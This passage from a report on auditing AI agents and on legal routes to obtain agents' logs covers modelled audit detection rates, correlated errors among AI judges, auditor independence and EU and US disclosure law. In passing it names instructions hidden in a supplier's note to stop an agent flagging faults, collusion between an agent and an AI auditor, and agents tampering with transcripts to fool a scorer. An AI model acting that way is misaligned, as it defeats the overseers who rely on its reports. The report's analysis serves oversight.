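Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an imaginary agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags mismatches. They consider four faults: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent flagging a problem, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor.

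They find that a conventional internal audit, in which the company's own team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs, would uncover and report 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed. It would uncover no cases of the other two faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the 5.9% from assumed inputs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first's. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. When they vary the 90% between 80% and 95%, and the 60% between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for a real system. The calculation also leaves out anything the human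 team would find by its own testing, which in a good audit department could be most of the findings.

The zeros follow from the assumption that an auditor cannot find a rewritten log or secret coordination in records that the operator or provider could have altered. They do not depend on those percentages.

The same calculation gives these results for other arrangements:

| Who audits, and with what | Grades for control, components and evidence | Overall grade | Hidden instructions found and reported | Rewritten logs found and reported |
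|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal team, unrelated components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Regulator's appointee, unrelated components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90.0% |

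On hidden instructions, the internal team with unrelated components does almost six times as well as the outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. This gap mostly follows from the assumed inputs, though it is striking to anyone who equates independence with being an outsider. If the best component grade is worth less than assumed, the team's result falls from 51.6% to 30.6%.

The regulator's appointee has the highest possible grades for control and components, but it never catches a rewritten log, because even a fully independent auditor can't make up for records that the audited party was free to change.

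The lowest-grade rule also has a weakness. The internal team in the table's third row fails the high-risk minimum because of its reporting line, but its worst result, 51.6%, is better than the minimum's, 45.8%. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from useless to fairly good in the calculation. Averaging the three grades would be worse, since the average overstated the protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall grade as a summary, which seems right.

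### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

The inputs are guesses, but researchers have measured how often AI models err together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

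The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a panel of equally accurate but independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges.

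Ghanem and Al-Bander base their assumption about auditors from different vendors on Kohli's study, but the study gives less support to the idea that changing vendors makes a large difference. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. The assumptions behind the 5.9% figure imply a much wider gap, with a correlation of roughly 0.68 for two versions of one model family and 0.44 across vendors. Kohli had only two same-developer pairs and no pairs of identical models, so the study cannot rule out the wider gap. But it suggests that a firm shouldn't pay much extra for an auditor just because its AI tool comes from a different vendor.

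Other studies also find that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that AI judges favour models like themselves. If the trend continues, swapping one strong model for another will add less independence each year.

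In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

All these tests used questions with fixed answers. Reviewing someone else's work is closer to auditing, and the evidence there is more mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. A single review by a strong model from another developer did about as well as one by the original model in a fresh session, although the two found partly different errors. One review from each model found 56.7% of the errors between them, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by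 the strong outside model, so the gain may have come from that model being more capable rather than from using a different model.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) let reviewing models change the code they reviewed. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by Codex GPT-5.5, it repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Codex also repaired 21 of its own programs and broke 6, which seems to contradict the idea that a checker from the same family adds almost nothing. A firm choosing an AI auditor should probably consider first how well it does the job and then whether its mistakes differ from the agent's, and brand names are a poor guide to either.

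For the press email, the simplest solution is to use a fixed rule instead of an AI judge wherever a fixed rule will do. A short program that checks for a grant behind every delivery will not change its result because of a sentence in a document. It can still be wrong if its author misread the firm's policy in the same way as the person who configured the agent.

### Who pays the auditor

Payment can also compromise an auditor's independence, and this problem is much older than that of shared components. An auditor whose fee depends on a good result has a reason to give one. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, rules out such fees. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor on a flat fee still wants the client to hire it again. Companies that pick their own auditors can also shop around for lenient ones, which then take business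 from stricter auditors.

Brundage and colleagues would limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other professions usually consider independence at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. An audit firm with eight equal clients gets 12.5% from each, so it would meet the 15% limit but exceed the 10% one. So few developers build the most capable models that specialist auditors could hardly stay below either limit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a higher one may be necessary. Auditors of ordinary operators should find it much easier, since thousands of firms like Zhao's run agents and none of them would be a dominant client.

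Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor, and a public register of auditors' financial ties. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm, a rule California's law on AI auditors adopted only in part. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the companies they audit.

These rules can exclude many of the people who best understand the newest models, because they have worked for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. That keeps their knowledge available, but a lead auditor who understands less than the subcontractor may just sign what the subcontractor writes.

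A more radical remedy is to have somebody else pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, customers in sensitive industries, and a levy on the whole industry. They find little evidence about how well any of these works and recommend none, although in January 2026 they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of that year. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Before selling a policy to Zhao's firm, an insurer would want to know that the agent can email anyone. After the press email, though, the insurer would save money if its auditor found that the firm had broken the policy's conditions, so the firm would have reason to distrust that auditor too.

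Even when someone other than the developer pays, assessors still depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. METR felt this pressure at OpenAI even without a fee. The top grade for control therefore requires enforceable access as well as an outside payer.

### Financial audit before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial auditing has already been through one large reform of this kind. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, and it risked losing both fees if it upset the client.

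Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has one title on a new oversight board and another on auditor independence.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees auditors of public companies | Mostly the profession itself | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines them |
| Consulting for audit clients | Common | The Act bans many services, and others need approval in advance |
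| How long one partner may lead an audit | The profession's own limit | Five years in a row |
| Moving to a senior finance job with the client | No waiting period in statute | One year, or the firm loses the right to audit that client |
| Who pays for the audit | The audited company | The audited company |

The last row did not change. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but the Act did not require them to. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, auditors of US public companies still get grade 2 for control.

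The reform did stop the overseer from relying on auditors for its income. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) reports that $306.0 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers. The PCAOB is roughly the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. Their version might test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments would appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing, to keep any one government or industry from capturing it.

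The American version has had mixed results. Inspectors keep finding box-ticking and inattention to detail, according to Brundage and colleagues, and auditors still have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. But audits may be getting better. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the board's staff saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of inspected firms.

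Enforcement has moved the other way. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors in 2025 by the PCAOB and its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), down from 58 the year before. Penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million, and the PCAOB imposed 98% of its share of that total before its chair resigned in July. The timing suggests that the change of leadership contributed more to the fall than any improvement in audits. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the new chair favours reassessing the inspection programme, and that a quality-control standard for audit firms has been delayed. The SEC, which also approves the PCAOB's budget, cut it by 9.4% for 2026.

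An overseer of AI auditors would face the same changing political conditions. An auditor's registration therefore gives people relying on an AI audit little assurance unless the registering body is currently inspecting anyone.

### What insiders know

Defenders of internal checking reasonably reply that an outsider can be fully independent and still know almost nothing about the company. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors of AI companies mostly test the product, and typically cannot see the company's decision-making, its safety culture or the AI systems it uses only internally. At Zhao's firm, an internal auditor could learn from a casual conversation that the agent's settings had never matched the policy on grants. An outside firm with three days and a folder of selected logs might never ask whether the two matched.

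The internal auditor also knows which parts of the record to distrust. For example, an auditor who was at the firm when it lost an hour of the authorization log would not need a forensic test to find the gap.

But a checker who knows about a fault may not report it. Brundage and colleagues cite an internal survey of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Although these employees had full access, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The survey doesn't show how many of them kept quiet, so it can't confirm the 60% reporting rate that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for internal teams, but it does show that the rate is unlikely to be close to 100%.

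The reply therefore works best when the audit is for the firm's own management, which wants to find faults and can act on them. Clients and complainants need someone who will tell them what the firm would prefer not to disclose, so Brundage and colleagues do not count an internal audit department as independent, however separate it is from the product team.

### Planting faults to find out

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment that would replace their assumed inputs with measurements. Researchers would plant the four faults in test agents, plus a fifth, records fabricated at the start. AI auditors at each component grade would look for them. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could measure how often agent and auditor missed the same one, and whether the component grade predicted these shared misses. Panels of three or more auditors would show whether every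 model in a family misses the same faults. The researchers should also count false alarms, which the present calculation omits, because an auditor that flags everything will find every fault.

That experiment would test the component scale but not the control scale, which depends on people. To test the control scale, the researchers could plant the same faults for two groups to find: internal auditors with full access, and outside auditors with the limited access that companies usually grant. The audited company should pay some of the outsiders and be able to rehire them, while a common fund should pay the others and assign them at random. The researchers would record separately what each auditor found and what each reported.

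If the insiders found more faults but reported fewer, a firm like Zhao's should have its own staff search for faults and send their findings directly to an outsider before any manager edits them.

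## Who can make the operator produce the records?

The person whose details Zhao's firm sent to the press needs the agent's log, the grant log and the gateway log, but the firm holds all three. If the logs contain no approval for the email, the firm has a strong reason to withhold them.

People disagree about whether the law has to overcome that reluctance. Supporters of compulsion argue that operators will otherwise volunteer only the records that help them. Opponents expect contracts, insurance and fear of bad publicity to bring out most of the records that matter, with less bureaucracy.

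On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over a closely related question, whether Europe needs a new AI liability act. Socialist and Green members called for one, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The European Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Among other things, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

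### What contracts, insurers and publicity can bring out

A client that sends its papers to Zhao's firm can write its own disclosure rule. The contract could require the firm to hand over the matching entries from all three logs within ten days of a complaint, and could treat any email without a grant as unapproved. No statute is that fast or exact. If the firm refused, the client could end the contract or sue for breach. Some lawyers already give similar advice. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, tells life science companies that their contracts with developers should include access to the information they need to investigate a safety issue.

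But contracts tend to favour the stronger party. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause. A small business is unlikely to persuade a bank to change its terms. Contracts also do not help the person in the leaked file, who probably never signed one.

An insurer has more leverage over an operator than most clients do. Before selling a liability policy, it can ask for the agent's settings and a sample of its logs, and make record-keeping a condition of cover. Liability policies usually require the policyholder to cooperate after an incident, so an operator that withholds its records may have to pay the claim itself. But the insurer wants the records for its own decisions and has no general duty to share them with the complainant. It also has good reason not to share them while it is defending the operator against the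 claim.

Publicity can get an operator to produce records when outsiders already know something has happened. OpenAI let outside researchers in only after Hugging Face had discovered the attack. An operator whose agent sends one file to one wrong address faces far less public pressure.

People in the EU and the UK also have a right under data protection law, without needing a contract, to ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can extend that by two months if the request is complex. The complainant could use this right to obtain the parts of the agent's log that concern them. But the firm can withhold other people's data, and a grant that names only an employee, a recipient and a file hash may not count as the complainant's data, so the complainant might not obtain the missing grant.

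### What authorities can demand

The EU AI Act's *Article 21* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give authorities, on a reasoned request, the systems' automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers must also supply the documents needed to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Neither this duty nor the duty to keep logs will apply to any high-risk system before December 2027. A provider that refused a request would probably be liable to the same fines as for breaching its other high-risk duties.

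The wording about control matters a great deal for agents, because the provider may have no logs to hand over if the operator runs the agent on its own machines. Article 21 does not mention deployers. Article 26 gives them only a general duty to cooperate with the authorities, although an authority could reasonably treat a request for logs as part of that duty.

Article 21 also does little for a person in a dispute. A complainant can ask an authority to look into a case but cannot make it request the logs. If the authority obtains them, it must keep them confidential under Article 78. It could learn that nobody approved an email and fine the firm, while the complainant would still have to prove the same fact in court with other evidence.

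Authorities already have some powers over the largest developers. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report some incidents without being asked. It applies to companies that train the largest models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

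The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

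It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face met any of these. Nobody was hurt, and the agents that tampered with their transcripts seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer. The law would not cover Zhao's firm.

Under SB 53, an incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state does not receive any logs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. The law should help officials learn that an incident has occurred, and a court or investigator could then ask for the records. But the reports are exempt from public records requests, so somebody who was harmed might never find out that one existed.

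### What European courts can order

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a stronger legal tool. It replaces a 1985 law under which manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The new directive counts software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a patient's prescriptions orders ten times the correct dose, and the patient falls ill. The Directive's Articles 9 and 10 would then work roughly as follows:

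1. The patient sues the agent's manufacturer and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the pharmacy's order confirmation and the hospital's notes.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require it in an easily understandable form, so the manufacturer may have to compile a readable account from millions of log entries.
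3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The patient must still prove the damage and its cause. If the damage is of a kind that the defect typically produces, the court presumes the causal link too.
5. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

The disclosed logs may be too complex to settle the matter. If that makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, Article 10 lets the court presume either one once the patient shows that it is likely. Under the preamble, the patient does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify.

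This reverses the usual incentive to withhold a damaging log, at least in the cases the Directive covers, which do not include the press email. The Directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. According to the preamble, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own. If an agent leaks a medical file or pays the wrong account, the victim has to rely on other laws.

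The Directive is also aimed at manufacturers. A firm becomes a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, sells one under its own name or substantially modifies one. A firm that buys an agent and runs it unchanged does not, so the operator who holds the logs may not be the defendant.

Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but the Directive does not specify what happens if the defendant deleted a log before the claim arrived. The preamble states that courts should presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires. This helps only where a law requires logging, and most agents fall outside the AI Act's logging rules. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, whereas an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company could therefore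 comply with the AI Act and still have deleted its logs before a claim arrives.

### Which countries have the new rules

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 less than four months before the deadline. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress.

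Germany has since finished, publishing its Act on 27 October. Other countries were still behind in the last week before the deadline. On 4 December, Matheson noted that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline. On the same day, Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

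When a country is late to implement the Directive, claimants there are affected because an EU directive does not by itself create duties that one private party can enforce against another. Until Austria passes its law, a patient there probably cannot use Article 9 to demand a software company's logs, though Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An agent on sale before then stays under the 1985 law until its manufacturer substantially modifies it.

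Germany went further than the Directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence, including suppliers, software companies and the authorities that monitor product safety. This helps in cases involving AI agents, where several companies may hold parts of the record. If a patient sued the manufacturer, the court could order the clinic that ran the agent to produce its logs. A refusal leads to a presumption of a defect only when the defendant is the one refusing, since it would be unfair to punish the manufacturer for the clinic's refusal. A third party that refuses faces penalties and coercive measures, though it may withhold its own trade secrets.

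Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, comes closest to solving the complainant's problem. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, it covers any civil claim for damage caused by using an AI system, whether or not the parties have a contract. A court can order the other side or a third party to produce system logs, technical documentation and information about human oversight. The claimant must first present facts that make the claim plausible, including the link between the system's output and the damage. If the other side refuses without justification to produce documentation that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If it withholds other evidence in the same way, the court may draw unfavourable conclusions. A third party that refuses risks a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, which a large cloud company could easily afford.

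Under this decree, the person in the leaked file could sue an Italian version of Zhao's firm and ask for the grant log. The claimant could also ask whether the firm has liability insurance. The firm would then have 30 days to identify the insurer and the policy, and the claimant could sue the insurer directly, up to the policy's limits. The insurer therefore has its own reason to insist that the firm keep good records, because it may need them to defend the case.

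### The ChatGPT logs

American courts have long been able to make each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. The copyright suits against OpenAI are a good test of how well discovery works against an AI company. The New York Times sued in December 2023, other news organisations followed, and all of them wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Most of the evidence was in users' conversations, which OpenAI holds. These are chat logs rather than records of an agent's actions, but the publishers, like a complainant against an agent's operator, needed files held by their opponent.

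The Times made its first requests in February 2024. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete, which caused a public argument about privacy. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Wang refused to reconsider, finding that the logs were relevant and that safeguards including anonymisation protected users (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order.

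OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations it found. Wang rejected that proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). She was probably right, since METR also had to ask OpenAI for more after receiving transcripts the company had picked.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI.

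On 9 July, the publishers again asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and that the deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its own data. By their count, getting this far had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. They also say OpenAI redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they were unusable.

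The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying. The jury would have to accept that finding. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people, according to *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman), a report by the Daily News, which is one of the plaintiffs. In August OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December. In November the publishers were still waiting for a decision on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

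More than 22 months passed between the first request and Stein's ruling on the sample. The court made an unwilling company produce the logs, but only for plaintiffs who could afford years of litigation. A claimant with one leaked file would need only a few entries, which would give the firm much less to object to, but few individuals could afford a lawyer to request them.

### The routes compared

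| Route | Who may ask | For what | How fast | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party to the contract | Whatever the parties agreed | The agreed deadline, possibly days | Termination or a claim for damages |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | Records about the risk or the claim | Before cover starts, and after an incident | No cover, or no payment |
| Data protection request (EU and UK) | The person the data concern | A copy of their own data | One month, or three if complex | A complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit |
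| AI Act, Article 21 | A competent authority | Documents, and logs under the provider's control | On request, from December 2027 at the earliest | Probably a fine |
| SB 53 | Nobody needs to ask | A short report of a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Product Liability Directive | An injured person who has sued | Relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal | During the lawsuit | Presumption that the product was defective |
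| Italy's Decree 160/2026 | Anyone suing over damage from an AI system | Logs, technical documents, oversight information | During the lawsuit | Facts taken as admitted or other inferences; a small penalty for third parties |
| US discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Relevant records, in proportion to the case | Possibly years if the other side resists | Penalties set by the court |

People who already have some power over the operator can get its records fastest. A stranger whom the agent harmed usually has to sue first, and by then the operator may have deleted the log. A short letter telling the operator to preserve its records is therefore probably the most useful thing a complainant can send in the first week, because deleting them after that is much harder to excuse.

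### What it costs to keep records and hand them over

Storing the records is the smallest cost. Suppose each of the 2,000 emails that Zhao's agent sends in a month leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes of text. The transcripts would add up to 0.8 gigabytes a month, or about 29 gigabytes after three years. At roughly two US cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, the firm would then pay less than a dollar a month. A company with hundreds of millions of users pays much more, but it also has more money.

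Privacy is a bigger constraint. An agent that reads a client's papers copies parts of them into its log, including details about people who have never heard of the firm. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. They can keep data for legal claims, but they can't keep everything forever just because somebody might sue. Zhao's firm could reasonably store the basic facts of each email, such as the recipient, the file hash and the grant, for the three years in which a claim might arrive, and delete the full transcripts much sooner unless someone complains. The stored facts would settle most disputes about approval, but the firm would lose the evidence of planted instructions if a complaint came after the transcripts were deleted.

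Handing over records can also expose people. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations belong to users who have nothing to do with the newspapers' case. Anonymisation protects them, but every redaction removes information a reader might need.

A court may even make the logs public. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations belonging to the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that Corley found no compelling reason to keep the logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on building weapons. The case is exceptional because much of the material had already appeared in the press. Even so, an operator that expects its logs to become public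 may decide to record less.

Companies most readily object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and the courts have the best answer to that objection. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can restrict access to documents and hearings. Germany's new law adds an expert who examines sensitive material such as source code or training data. At first, only the other side's lawyers can see the expert's findings, and the court then decides how much of them to admit. Trade secrets should hardly matter in a dispute like the one over the press email, because a list of recipients and approvals reveals nothing about how a model works.

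Disclosure can also reach a company's internal discussions. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so an in-house lawyer's email raising concerns about an agent's settings could end up in court. Some companies will respond by writing fewer such emails, which would leave later investigators with fewer records.

Records held by several firms are the hardest to bring together. A claimant may have to ask the operator, the email tool's vendor, the model's supplier and a cloud company, each with its own deletion schedule. The German and Italian rules on third parties help if the claimant knows whom to name. An operator could make this much easier by keeping a list of every outside service its agent called.

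### A customer with a screenshot

Occasionally the customer already has the record. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

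Moffatt took his case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so he did not need the airline's logs. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

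Air Canada also relied on its terms and conditions but did not supply the relevant part of them, so Rivers ruled that it had failed to prove that defence. This was the ordinary burden of proof, under which a party that relies on a document has to produce it. The airline needed the record for its own case, whereas in the dispute over the press email the complainant needs it, so under the same rule its absence would count against the complainant.

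The decision is therefore encouraging on responsibility but less useful on records. A chatbot's answer appears on the customer's screen, but an agent that works through a folder of documents shows nothing to the people those documents describe. Where an agent deals directly with a customer, the operator could send the customer a signed copy of each action. This would cost almost nothing, and disputes like Moffatt's would seldom depend on whether someone had taken a screenshot.

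### When the record is missing

When Zhao's firm lost an hour of its grant log, the auditor judged an email from that hour "undecidable". A court still has to decide who bears the loss. In most lawsuits the claimant does, because the claimant has to prove the case.

American federal courts shift some of that burden when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to remedy the harm. It may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A firm that carelessly loses an hour of logs is therefore fairly safe. The duty to keep records also begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit, so routine deletion before any complaint is not penalised. Courts can separately punish a party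 for disobeying an order, which is one reason the publishers stress that OpenAI's deletions continued after the preservation order.

A simpler rule would count missing logs against the operator unless it could prove its case another way. The operator chose the agent, the logging software and the retention period, and it can prevent gaps in the logs far more easily than anyone else, while the affected person can do nothing about them.

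Some invented numbers indicate what the rule would change. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a dispute over €200,000, and its complete logs would show it to be at fault in 60% of such disputes. Good logging costs it €500 a year. If the firm keeps logs, it expects to pay 0.01 × 0.6 × €200,000 = €1,200 in damages, plus the €500, or €1,700 in total. Without logs, the result depends on who bears the gap:

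| Who bears the gap | Yearly cost with logs | Yearly cost without logs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | €1,700 | €0 |
| The operator | €1,700 | €2,000 |

When the claimant bears the consequences of missing records, the firm saves money by not keeping logs. Under the rule, keeping logs saves the firm money if it costs less than q(1 − p)H, where q is the chance of a dispute, p the chance that the logs would show fault, and H the damages. Here that limit is €800, which is more than logging costs.

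The formula also shows a weakness in the rule. If the firm's agent is so badly run that the logs would show fault in 95% of disputes, the limit falls to €100, and the firm again does better without logs. Its victims would still be compensated, because the court would presume fault, but nobody would learn what had gone wrong. To make this firm keep records, the law would need a separate penalty for having none. In this example, a fine of just over €40,000 whenever a dispute revealed that the records were missing would be enough. The AI Act's fines could serve as that penalty for high-risk systems.

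Forgery is a more serious problem. If a firm would lose the case over a missing entry but not over a false one, a dishonest firm will backdate a grant. The rule would then punish the honest firm that admits to losing an hour of its log. To prevent this, courts would have to give full weight only to records that an outsider can confirm, such as logs whose fingerprints the firm has already sent to a witness. The rule might persuade more firms to use a witness.

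Claimants could also abuse the rule by suing over trivial matters in the hope that a log is missing. The Directive's requirement that a claim be plausible before the court orders disclosure would stop many of these suits. A time limit would help too, since it seems fair to hold a missing log against the operator only while a claim could reasonably still arrive, and not, for example, nine years after an email was sent. Some firms would still respond by keeping too many records, so the rule should cover only specified entries, such as the recipient, the file and the approval.

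With these limits, the rule would be better than leaving the loss with the affected person. It should decide only who pays, and the auditor's verdict should still be "undecidable", because a presumption is not evidence that nobody approved the email.

### Comparing requests with and without legal force

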